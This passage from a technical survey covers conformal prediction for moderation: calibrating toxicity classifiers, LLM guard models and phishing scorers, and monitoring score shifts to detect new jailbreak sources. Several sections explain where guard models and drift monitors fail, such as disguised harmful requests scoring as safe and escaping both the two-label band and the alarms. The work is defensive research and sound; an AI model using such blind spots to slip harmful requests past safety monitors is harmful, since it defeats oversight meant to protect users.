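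The checking matters because a method can track disagreement well on Civil Comments and have almost no value on another platform. This happened with his own signal. He asked System One about six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and measured how undecided its answers were on average. This raised the AUROC for finding disputed comments from 0.46 to 0.75 on the large Civil Comments sample. The AUROC was only 0.52 on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, whose annotators had answered a different question.

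### Label-by-label sets on Wikipedia comments

Villate-Castillo and colleagues send two-label comments to a person, whereas Örnbratt (2025), in *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification*, sends the comments that get no label. Örnbratt used 159,571 Wikipedia comments marked for six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and added a seventh label, "non-toxic", for comments with none of the six. He then fine-tuned the language model BERT and calibrated a separate threshold for each label.

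A comment can't be both non-toxic and an insult, so Örnbratt treats a prediction set that mixes "non-toxic" with any toxic label as an uncertain case. This is the closest equivalent of a two-label set. He suggests sending comments with an empty set to a person too. In his version with the most training data, empty sets first appeared when he raised the tolerated error rate to 5%, and they were common at 20%. The classifier was already about 97% accurate on the "non-toxic" label, and the method should produce empty sets at those rates when a classifier makes so few errors.

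In a second version, Örnbratt used most of the data for calibration and only 20% for training. At a tolerated error rate of 1%, that version sometimes returned all seven labels, and its sets averaged about 0.2 labels more than the first version's. Both versions used the same test comments, so the difference came from how he divided the rest of the data. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), in *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, likewise describe empty sets as a system's way of abstaining when it is uncertain.

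A label-by-label approach has trouble with rare labels. With only 62 calibration examples of threats, Örnbratt had to add about 15.5 percentage points to the tolerated error rate to be 95% confident that the resulting rate would hold for his particular calibration set. Few teams would accept that increase for threats. His dataset records only a yes or no for each label, not how the annotators split, so the experiment demonstrates coverage but can't show whether mixed or empty sets fall on disputed comments.

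### Whose labels the sets cover

A classifier may be less confident when predicting some annotators' labels than others'. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty of 11 models on messages labelled by women and by non-white annotators. Some of the models predicted these annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence.

For example, a classifier might correctly lean toward "harmful" on a slur, with a score of 0.55, and still produce a set with both labels. The comment would then look borderline even if every woman on the panel called it toxic and nobody disagreed. If this happens to many comments that matter to one group, that group's complaints will wait for review while the system settles other people's immediately. A team can check for this by finding the comments that each group of annotators labels unanimously and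 comparing how often they get both labels.

### An experiment that could decide the question

None of these studies tested whether the same comments still receive both labels when the classifier changes. If the objection to the operational view is right, many would not. If most did, and new annotators also disagreed about them, there would be much stronger evidence that two-label sets identify borderline cases.

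Such an experiment needs many annotators for each comment. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15, because adding more rarely changes the measured disagreement much. The offensiveness dataset that Lai and colleagues used has about 32 annotators for each of its 4,554 messages, which come from Wikipedia discussion pages and Civil Comments. Researchers could randomly divide each message's annotators into two panels of about 16, using one panel's votes as calibration labels and the other's to measure disagreement, so that the same chance votes can't affect both and make the sets look better than they are. They would also need a random sample of ordinary traffic, where most comments are harmless, and comments that none of the classifiers had seen in training.

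Researchers should then train several classifiers of different designs on different data. They should choose α separately for each classifier so that every one gives two labels to the same share of comments, say 10%. A fixed α would be a poor basis for comparison because the more accurate classifiers would return few or no two-label sets.

With 4,000 test comments, each classifier would then flag 400, and two unrelated classifiers would share about 40 of these by chance. An overlap of 300 would mean that two-label status depends largely on the comment, while an overlap of 60 would mean that it depends largely on the classifier. The second panel's votes would help to interpret each group of comments, as the table shows.

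| Classifiers that give the comment two labels | Annotators split | Annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all | Candidate for a borderline case | Weakness that the classifiers share |
| Only one or two | Disputed comment that most classifiers miss | Weakness of those classifiers |
| None | Disputed comment that the whole approach misses | Clear case |

The top-right cell is important because classifiers often learn from similar text. Five classifiers could all give two labels to clear comments in Welsh, and the high overlap alone would make those comments seem vague. Researchers could estimate the size of this problem by including comments in dialects that the training data under-represent and asking speakers of those dialects to label them. They could also ask some annotators to label the same comments again a month later, to separate people who are unsure from people who firmly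 disagree with each other.

The experiment should also compare classifiers trained on majority votes with classifiers trained on the full distribution of votes. If both labels share a threshold and a fixed number of comments get two labels, changing only the calibration labels doesn't affect which comments those are. Supporters of calibrating on disagreement would therefore have to show that training on the full distribution moves the scores of disputed comments towards the middle.

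A smaller version could come first. Villate-Castillo and colleagues have published their code and logs, and they tested the four models they trained on the same 38,855 comments. Counting the comments that get two labels from all four should take little work. The models share a DistilBERT base and the same training comments, so a high overlap would prove little, but a low overlap would mean that two-label status changes even between nearly identical classifiers.

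## What happens when a language model scores harmful requests

Many chatbot developers screen requests with a guard model, a language model that takes a request and a safety policy as input and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The experiments on toxic comments used smaller classifiers, so their results may not apply to guard models. No published study appears to have built conformal sets from a guard model's scores and identified which requests got both labels.

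Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test on harmful requests in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to sort prompts into 14 labels, "safe" and 13 kinds of risk, and built prediction sets for 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial rewrites. In one setting, the sets for the rewrites averaged 3.0 labels, and 72% of them contained the correct label. A set of three labels leaves open whether the request is harmful if it contains "safe" and two risks, but not if it contains three risks. The published coverage and average size don't show how many sets were of each kind. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, also study guarantees for toxicity classifiers, but for regions of a model's internal representations instead of sets of labels.

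### How a guard model produces a harm score

Before a guard model writes its verdict, it gives every word it could write next a number called a logit. Higher logits make a word more likely. In October 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explained how to get a probability from these numbers. Let u be the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe". Ignoring every other word, the harm score is

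h = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ).

The harm score depends only on the gap u − s. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, 3 gives 0.95 and 5 gives 0.993. The bike-lock request's score of 0.45 corresponds to a gap of −0.2.

A score falls between 0.35 and 0.65 only when the two logits are within about 0.6 of each other. Training usually pushes them much further apart, because a model that already gives the right verdict can still lower its training penalty by widening the gap. Few requests therefore score in the middle, whether or not the model's confidence is justified.

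### How overconfident guard models are

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks: three versions of Llama-Guard, two of Aegis-Guard, two HarmBench classifiers, MD-Judge and WildGuard. They measured expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 95% confident in 200 verdicts and gets 160 right, the difference for that group is 15 percentage points.

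For classifying requests, the average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard. For classifying chatbots' answers, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. On one set of requests, most verdicts from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had at least 90% confidence. On jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

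They also tested inputs with almost no content. Aegis-Guard-P, one of the two Aegis models, gave a single blank space a 53.1% probability of being safe, a harm score of 0.47. Llama-Guard3 gave the same score to the single word "unsafe". At q = 0.65, both inputs would get a two-label set, even though a blank message is not a borderline case.

These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and some later ones do better. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models with four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The guard models were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content of kinds outside their documented coverage.

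Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, flagged 85% of the safe items as harmful and missed 8% of the harmful ones. With separate thresholds for the two classes and a 10% error rate for each, up to three-quarters of the safe items would get both labels, because the upper cut-off would have to be above the scores of 90% of the safe items. People reviewing the items with both labels would mostly be correcting the model's bias towards "unsafe".

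### Overconfidence affects bands and prediction sets differently

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides both logits by the same number T before computing h. When Hu chose T for each general-purpose model using half of the items and tested it on the other half, calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. When Liu and colleagues chose T on one small benchmark and used it on the others, WildGuard's average calibration error for requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%.

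Suppose T = 4 is the right correction for some guard model. A corrected score of 0.7 corresponds to an original score of 0.97, and a corrected 0.3 to an original 0.03. A hand-set band from 0.3 to 0.7 on the original scores would therefore miss most of the requests whose corrected scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

Temperature scaling does not change conformal sets, as long as the computer stores the scores precisely enough. It keeps the nonconformity scores in the same order, so the threshold moves with them and the same requests get both labels. The conformal band would be wider on the original scores, perhaps from 0.03 to 0.97.

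Confident mistakes are a more serious problem for prediction sets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models by the share of test items they get wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, had a much higher share than the paper's own model. Given a shared threshold q and enough calibration data, a share greater than α puts q above 0.9, so every request scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 gets both labels. If the share is smaller than α, q is at most 0.9, and each of these mistakes gets only the wrong label and never reaches a reviewer.

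Guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict can produce almost no intermediate scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of such a model's scores were pinned at 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning had already settled the verdict. When false positives were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. A guard model that wrote only the label had a calibration error of 4.3%. Conformal prediction can do little to identify borderline cases from pinned scores, because nearly every request gets both labels if the model's error rate is above α, and almost none does if it is below.

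### Emails scored by Claude and GPT-4o

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied conformal thresholds on scores from large language models, but for emails, not chatbot requests. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that each email was phishing, and fine-tuned BERT on 26,202 emails for comparison. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones. In the whole collection, 71% of the unwanted emails were spam and the rest were phishing. The experiment shows how thresholds behave when a language model supplies the scores. It can't show whether prediction sets find vague cases, because whether an email is phishing is usually a fact about its sender.

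BERT produced 1,176 distinct scores, while Claude produced 11 and GPT-4o produced 10. Claude and GPT-4o both gave scores of 0.3 and 0.7 but none in between, so a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would have contained no emails for either model.

The conformal threshold came from 2,000 legitimate emails that were not used in training. If k of them score at least as high as a new email, the new email's p-value is (k + 1) / 2,001.

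With a 1% target for false positives, the system flags an email when its p-value is at most 1%. This means that at most 19 of the 2,000 calibration emails score as high as the flagged email or higher. Bista and colleagues compared this method with a threshold chosen on a separate validation set.

| Scorer | Threshold | Unwanted emails caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Validation | 99.6% | 0.8% |
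| BERT | Conformal | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Validation | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Validation | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 56.4% | 0.1% |

They also tried correcting the scores before choosing the validation threshold, with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. Neither method changed any figure in the table for Claude or GPT-4o, because neither can separate emails with the same score.

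Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's 4.0%, because the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about half a point. More likely, the 1% mark fell inside a group of emails with the same score and the rule flagged the whole group. If so, much of the conformal method's advantage here comes from treating ties cautiously, which a careful engineer could also do by hand. Bista and colleagues do not claim that the method improves how well the scores separate the two classes, and they note that someone who knew the test labels could pick a raw threshold that matches the conformal one exactly.

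### Ties and random tie-breaking

GPT-4o's recall fell so far because one cut-off on its scores flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and the next flagged 1.5%. Meeting a 1% target meant using the stricter cut-off, which lost 32 points of recall. Raising the target to 5% brought recall back to 88.7%.

With random tie-breaking, the system can flag some emails and let through others with the same score. Suppose that 12 calibration emails score above 0.8 and 25 score exactly 0.8. A new email at 0.8 has a p-value of 38/2,001, or 1.9%, so the system lets it through. Random tie-breaking replaces the 38 with 12 + 26U, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the email whenever U is below about 0.31.

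This raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, with 1.1% of legitimate emails flagged. But 17.2% of its decisions depended on the random draw, and two runs with different draws disagreed on 7.0% of emails. For Claude, 4.7% of decisions depended on the draw. In moderation, someone whose request had a 31% chance of being flagged could resend it after a refusal and have a 69% chance of getting through. A system could compute the draw from the text so that repeated requests get the same answer, but changing one word would produce a new draw.

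Averaging several runs gives finer scores without random tie-breaking at the threshold. Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three for each email, which produced 105 distinct scores, compared with 33 for a single answer. At the 1% target, averaging raised recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, and the system flagged about 0.5% of legitimate emails in both cases. Three answers cost three times as much as one, and recall was still far below BERT's 99.5%.

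### Four tiers of action

Bista and colleagues use the p-values to choose between four actions. The last column shows the maximum number of legitimate emails that should reach each tier or a stricter one, on average, if 9,800 of 10,000 emails are legitimate.

| p-value | Action | Legitimate emails in this tier or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Clear automatically | All 9,800 |
| Above 1%, up to 10% | Send to an analyst | 980 |
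| Above 0.5%, up to 1% | Send to a specialist | 98 |
| 0.5% or less | Block, with a way to undo it | 49 |

Coarse scores can leave a tier empty. GPT-4o's results were identical at targets of 0.5% and 1%, so every email suspicious enough to send to the specialist would have been blocked instead.

The limits also assume that new legitimate emails resemble the calibration emails. The legitimate emails came from two collections, Enron and SpamAssassin, and only the SpamAssassin emails have technical headers. Bista and colleagues calibrated on one collection and tested on the other, with a 1% target. BERT flagged 2.1% of 801 SpamAssassin emails after calibration on Enron, compared with 1.1% after calibration on other SpamAssassin emails. This is weak evidence of a problem, since 2.1% is only 17 emails. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of 3,110 Enron emails after calibration on SpamAssassin, compared with 0.1%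 when both sets came from Enron. Claude flagged 0.6% of SpamAssassin emails and 0.8% of Enron emails, whichever collection it was calibrated on. Claude gave so few distinct scores that its cut-off probably didn't move, whereas GPT-4o's moved to the next score.

### Adding a second calibration set

The tiers are levels on a single scale of evidence against the label "legitimate". As in the one-sided test on Wikipedia comments, the calibration uses only harmless items, so the method never tests "phishing" as a label and can't return a two-label set. The method also doesn't limit the share of phishing that the system clears automatically.

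A second calibration set of known unwanted emails would provide the missing test and turn the method into class-conditional calibration. Emails that neither test rejects would then get both labels.

The published results allow a rough estimate of the effect on the emails, with error rates of 1% for legitimate emails and 5% for unwanted ones. Claude's upper cut-off catches 87.5% of unwanted emails. The lower cut-off can miss at most 5% of them, and one of Claude's cut-offs meets that limit, catching 97.0% while flagging 6.0% of legitimate emails. The band between the two would therefore hold at most about 9.5% of unwanted emails and 5.2% of legitimate ones. In a stream of 10,000 emails with 200 unwanted ones, the queue would hold up to about 530 emails, including up to about 19 unwanted ones.

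By the same method, GPT-4o's band would hold about 39% of unwanted emails. BERT would have no band, because its upper cut-off already catches 99.5% of unwanted emails, more than the required 95%. Its two cut-offs would cross, and emails between them would get the empty set. All three scorers scored the same emails, so the differences in which emails get both labels come entirely from the scorers.

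### A hand-set band on jailbreaks

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a hand-set score band on harmful requests using alias3-micro, a small cybersecurity model. The model first scores each request in about 8 milliseconds without writing anything. If the score is between 0.3 and 0.7, the system escalates the request to a slower check, in which the same model, not a human, writes out a verdict.

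The test used WildJailbreak, with 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, all written in the style of jailbreaks.

| Method | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Requests with a written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, cut-off 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | None |
| Score only, cut-off 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | None |
| Score with the 0.3–0.7 band | 94.4% | 14.8% | About 34% |
| Written verdict only | 96.6% | 14.3% | All |

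The second row is the fairer comparison for escalation, because outside the band the system flagged everything that scored at least 0.2. Compared with that row, about 750 written verdicts cleared only three harmless requests, but also about 22 harmful ones. Recall was 5.5 points higher with escalation than in the first row, and false alarms doubled, but nearly all the extra recall came from the lower cut-off. Written verdicts for every request did better than the band on both recall and false alarms, but cost more.

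The band also excluded requests that needed a second look. About 20 harmless requests scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and the system flagged all of them without a written verdict. These were about two-thirds of its 31 false alarms. At most 14 harmless requests scored 0.3 or higher, so nearly all of the 750 requests in the band were harmful.

Two calibrated thresholds would have produced a different band. A cut-off of 0.2 catches 95.5% of harmful requests, so a 5% error rate for harmful requests would start the band near 0.2. The same error rate for harmless requests would end it somewhat above 0.3, because 6.7% of harmless requests score at least 0.3. The band would include the 20 harmless requests and about 130 harmful ones that scored between 0.2 and 0.3.

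## How two-label sets behave when traffic or policy changes

The coverage guarantee applies to new requests that are exchangeable with the calibration set. A moderation team calibrates once and uses the thresholds for weeks or months, while users raise new topics, attackers try new wordings and managers rewrite the policy. Bista and colleagues' email thresholds gave somewhat different false-alarm rates when the calibration emails and new emails came from different collections.

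A team can always track the share of its requests that get both labels, because counting them takes no human judgement. But a constant share doesn't mean the system is still working, as the earlier example with 10,000 requests shows. In it, 200 requests are harmful, and all requests with harm scores from 0.3 to 0.6 get both labels. The system answers 5% of the harmful requests, refuses 2% of the safe ones, and gives both labels to 9.6% of all requests.

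### A larger proportion of harmful requests

Suppose harmful requests rise from 2% to 10% of traffic, but the mix of requests within each class stays the same. This is label shift. Class-conditional thresholds keep their guarantee because each label's threshold depends only on calibration items with that label. The system still answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of safe ones.

At those rates, the system now answers 50 harmful requests out of every 10,000 requests it receives, up from 10. The share of refusals that are wrong falls from 60% to about 22%, because there are more harmful requests to refuse. The two-label share rises from 9.6% to 11.3%, because harmful requests get both labels more often than safe ones do.

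A shared threshold doesn't have this protection, because its error rate is an average over the two classes. In Vovk's spam experiment, it missed the true label for 3.64% of ordinary email and 9.06% of spam. If spam rose from 39% to 80% of messages, the overall error rate would rise to about 8%, above the 5% target. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with showing in 2021 that reweighting the calibration items can correct for label shift, a change in the proportions of the classes, but the team would have to know or estimate the new proportions.

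Pure label shift is probably unusual in moderation. When harmful requests suddenly become more common, it is probably because people have found something new to ask for or a new way of asking.

### New safe topics and new kinds of harmful request

Suppose a television series about burglars prompts 1,000 extra requests about locks and alarms. All of them are safe under the policy, but the classifier scores each at 0.45, so they all get both labels and the two-label share rises from 9.6% to 17.8%. Coverage doesn't suffer, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one, but the review queue doubles.

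If the classifier had scored the same 1,000 requests at 0.7, the system would have refused them all. It would have refused about 11% of safe requests instead of 2%. The two-label share would have fallen to 8.7%, so an alarm set to detect a rise in that share would not have gone off.

New harmful requests can be harder to notice. Suppose a tenth of the harmful requests are of a new kind, perhaps disguised as questions about a novel, and the classifier scores most of them around 0.1. The system then gives those requests the single label "safe" and answers them. If it answers 80% of the new kind and still answers 5% of the old kind, its miss rate for harmful requests is

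0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%.

In the worked example, that means the system answers 16 of the 20 new requests and 9 of the 180 old ones, for a total of 25 harmful answers instead of 10. If the other four new requests land in the band, the queue shrinks from 960 requests to 958, too small a change to notice.

### A revised policy

A policy revision can change the correct labels without changing any request. Suppose the old policy allowed explanations of how to open a lock, and the new one forbids them. Among the 10,000 requests, 100 that the system was right to answer under the old policy now count as harmful. The classifier's scores and the thresholds haven't changed, so every prediction set stays the same. But a total of 300 requests now count as harmful, and the system answers 110 of them, or 36.7%.

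No statistic computed from the requests or the scores could reveal this. But the team knows when it revised the policy, so it can relabel the calibration set under the new rules and recompute the thresholds. Because the classifier still scores requests as it did under the old policy, the new thresholds may send many more requests to review. To miss only 5% of the 300 harmful requests, the system can answer at most 15 of the 110 that score below 0.3. If those 110 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, the lower cut-off has to fall to about 0.04, and every request scoring between 0.04 and 0.6 goes to review. The two-label share would then rise only after the team recalibrated, and would stay high until it retrained the classifier.

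Some policy changes happen gradually, without anyone rewriting the rules. For example, reviewers may come to treat a certain kind of joke as abusive. The labels then change gradually too, so the team has no obvious moment to recalibrate.

The table collects the results. All the figures are arithmetic on the invented example.

| Change | Requests with two labels | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests refused |
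|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 5% | 2% |
| Harmful requests rise from 2% to 10% of traffic | 11.3% | 5% | 2% |
| 1,000 extra safe requests scoring 0.45 | 17.8% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 extra safe requests scoring 0.7 | 8.7% | 5% | 11.1% |
| A tenth of harmful requests are of a new kind | 9.6% | 12.5% | 2% |
| The policy makes 100 more requests harmful | 9.6% | 36.7% | 2% |

The two-label share rises most in a case where coverage does not fall, and it barely changes under the two changes that raise the share of harmful requests answered.

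### How much coverage a change can cost

Barber and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that holds for any change. The coverage gap is the target coverage minus the actual coverage. For the ordinary method with n independent calibration items,

coverage gap ≤ 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n+1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced calibration item i and the one that produced the new item. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never produce the same item.

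When all the calibration items come from one distribution and the new items come from another at distance d, a simpler argument removes the factor of 2. For a fixed threshold, the probability that the set contains the correct label differs between the two distributions by at most d, so coverage is at least 1 − α − d. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the bound in this form.

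The new kind of harmful request changes 10% of harmful traffic, so the distance between the old and new harmful traffic is at most 10%. The miss rate for harmful requests therefore can't exceed 5% + 10% = 15%. The actual miss rate was 12.5%, close to the bound.

The bound can mislead a team that applies it to all requests together, because a small drop in overall coverage can hide a much larger drop among harmful requests. The policy revision relabelled 100 of 10,000 requests, so the distance is 1%, and overall coverage fell by one percentage point, from 97.9% to 96.9%. Among harmful requests, however, a third are newly harmful, so the distance is one third and the miss rate could reach about 38%. It actually reached 36.7%.

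Barber and colleagues also proved a sharper version that compares only the nonconformity scores, not the items themselves. If users adopt new slang that the classifier scores just as it scored the old words, this bound shows no loss of coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This suits conformal prediction because coverage depends only on the share of scores at or below q. The paper gives an example in which the total variation bound is useless but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports 90% coverage.

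A team can't calculate either bound from unlabelled traffic. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that estimating the total variation distance would require the correct labels of the new items. A team with those labels could measure coverage directly. The bounds are more useful for judging in advance how large a change must be to matter.

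Barber and colleagues suggest giving recent calibration items more weight, since recent traffic is likely to be closer to today's. Their weights shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past, such as 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, fixed weights like these preserve the coverage guarantee. On Australian electricity data whose patterns drifted, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

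Forgetting old data too quickly leaves too little calibration data to exclude labels at low error rates. With ρ = 0.99, the weights of a long history add up to about 99, so the calibration set works like one of roughly 100 items. With ρ = 0.9, they add up to about 9, and the method would need an error rate of at least 10% to exclude any label. At an error rate of 5% for harmful requests, it would put "harmful" in every set, and the system would never answer anything automatically.

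### Detecting a change from the scores

If the share of two-label sets is a poor alarm, monitoring all the scores might work better. Leong (2026) tested this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, using two versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, and the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which have 8 and 9 billion parameters.

In each run, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five altered collections, including paraphrases of harmful prompts, versions in Singlish and jailbreaks from public databases. A monitor computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the first 100 or 200 scores and the latest 100 or 200, and raised an alarm when the distance passed a threshold set on harmless streams.

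Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. With the shorter window, successful alarms came on average about 40 prompts after the change. The monitor never missed a change entirely, so all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

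The test was much easier than a moderation team's task. The traffic switched at a single step from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and Leong says the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of declining accuracy. One collection contained harmful passages hidden in long texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so for 200 of that collection's 300 examples the classifiers received only the harmless surrounding text.

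Leong also simulated traffic in which only some prompts were altered, with scores modelled on one classifier's reaction to paraphrases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when about 20% of prompts were altered. A method that accumulates small deviations over time reached the same detection rate with 4% altered, after about 930 prompts. In the worked example, the new harmful requests make up 0.2% of traffic, and most of them score 0.1, an ordinary score for a safe request, so neither monitor could be expected to detect them.

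Harmless changes can still trigger the alarm. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong built a stream of benign prompts from five sources, including general chat, code and creative writing. Setting the threshold on representative traffic would help, but that traffic won't include new safe topics. So monitoring all the scores has the same weakness as monitoring the two-label share, though it will catch some changes outside the band, such as the 1,000 safe requests that scored 0.7.

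Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from an attack method the defenders already know. Their detector, Persist-3, uses the internal representations of the language model under attack instead of a harm score.

For each known method, the detector compares a new prompt with calibration prompts from that method and computes a conformal p-value. It then averages −log p over the last ten prompts. This average should be about 1 if the prompts come from that method, and it would be about 3 if all ten p-values were 0.05. The detector takes the lowest average across the known methods, so it reacts only when the prompts fit none of them. It raises an alarm when this lowest average stays high for three steps in a row.

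Persist-3 had a detection rate of 0.458 for unfamiliar methods. A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, reached 0.648, but an earlier method affects its results for longer. When Qian and colleagues added either detector to an existing jailbreak defence, the share of originally successful attacks that were escalated rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream, including harmless ones.

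These results concern detecting a new source of attacks, and Qian and colleagues didn't examine which requests get two labels. The detector also relies on attack prompts arriving in a row, so it might suit monitoring a single account that keeps trying to break a chatbot. If 20 new attacks arrive among 10,000 requests from different people, ten of them will almost never arrive in a row.

### Reweighting the calibration set

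When the team knows how its traffic has changed, it may be able to correct the thresholds without new labels. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where the mix of items changes but each item would still get the same label. The weight for an item, w(x), is how common such items are now divided by how common they were at calibration.

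Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration requests are in English and 10 in Welsh, but half of today's requests are in Welsh. Each Welsh calibration item gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each English one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. In the threshold calculation, calibration item i then counts for a share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new request. The new request has a share too, w(x) over the same total, and the method treats its score as infinitely high. The threshold q is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary recipe.

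Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test items from the original mix, but 82.2% after they changed the mix. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, but it varied more across random splits of the data because a few heavily weighted items determine the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, the calibration set's effective size is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 36 for the 100 English and Welsh requests.

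The weighted method doesn't handle a revised policy, because it assumes that each item keeps its label. It also requires that any request possible now was possible at calibration, so if a disguise never appeared in the old traffic, there are no calibration items to weight. The coverage guarantee requires the true weights, which Tibshirani and colleagues knew because they created the shift themselves. Barber and colleagues add that with the wrong weights, the method doesn't guarantee coverage even when the traffic hasn't changed, while their own fixed weights do.

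In practice, a team would estimate the weights by training another classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives a request an 80% chance of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Lin and colleagues argue that such estimates are unreliable for text because it varies in too many ways at once. An unfamiliar request can get such a large weight that its share of the total weight exceeds α. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set includes every label.

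Lin and colleagues treat this as a defect, since a set with every possible answer to an exam question is useless. They replace the new item's weight with a number that depends only on the calibration items, by default the largest weight among them. For moderation, the defect could be an advantage. Giving both labels to a request unlike anything in the calibration set sends it to a person, which is a sensible way to handle a possible new attack. With the replacement weight, the same threshold applies to every new request, however unfamiliar it is.

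Leong tested estimated weights on the four safety classifiers, with a coverage target of 90%. For paraphrased harmful prompts, DeBERTa's coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. The other three classifiers lost between 51.5 and 72.5 percentage points of coverage, and reweighting recovered at most 1.5 points.

The weights had failed without producing an error message. The classifier that compared old and new prompts used internal representations with hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt, and it could separate the two groups perfectly. It therefore classified every calibration prompt as clearly old, and the software gave each one the lowest weight it allowed, 0.1. Equal weights carry no information about the change, so the method fell back to nearly the ordinary threshold. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, was misleading because 300 equal weights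 give the highest possible value, 300, which a team could easily mistake for a sign that the weights were working.

Leong then compressed the representations to 32 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong didn't repeat the compression test on the other kinds of change.

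The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so "coverage" after the change means the share of harmful prompts whose set includes "harmful". New weights change only the threshold q, and raising q can only add labels to sets, so a newly covered harmful prompt would go from {safe} to {safe, harmful}. That is the right outcome if it sends the prompt to a reviewer, but the higher threshold would also add labels to the sets of ordinary requests. Leong didn't measure the size of the sets or how many prompts would go to review, so reaching 88.5% coverage might require reviewing almost every prompt.

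### Thresholds that follow recent errors

Another approach is to make no assumption about the change and adjust the error rate after each mistake. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value αₜ that changes after every item:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

α is still the target, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set for item t missed the correct label and 0 if it contained it. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a 10% target, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.0005. Nine correct sets cancel out one miss, so αₜ holds steady when one set in ten misses.

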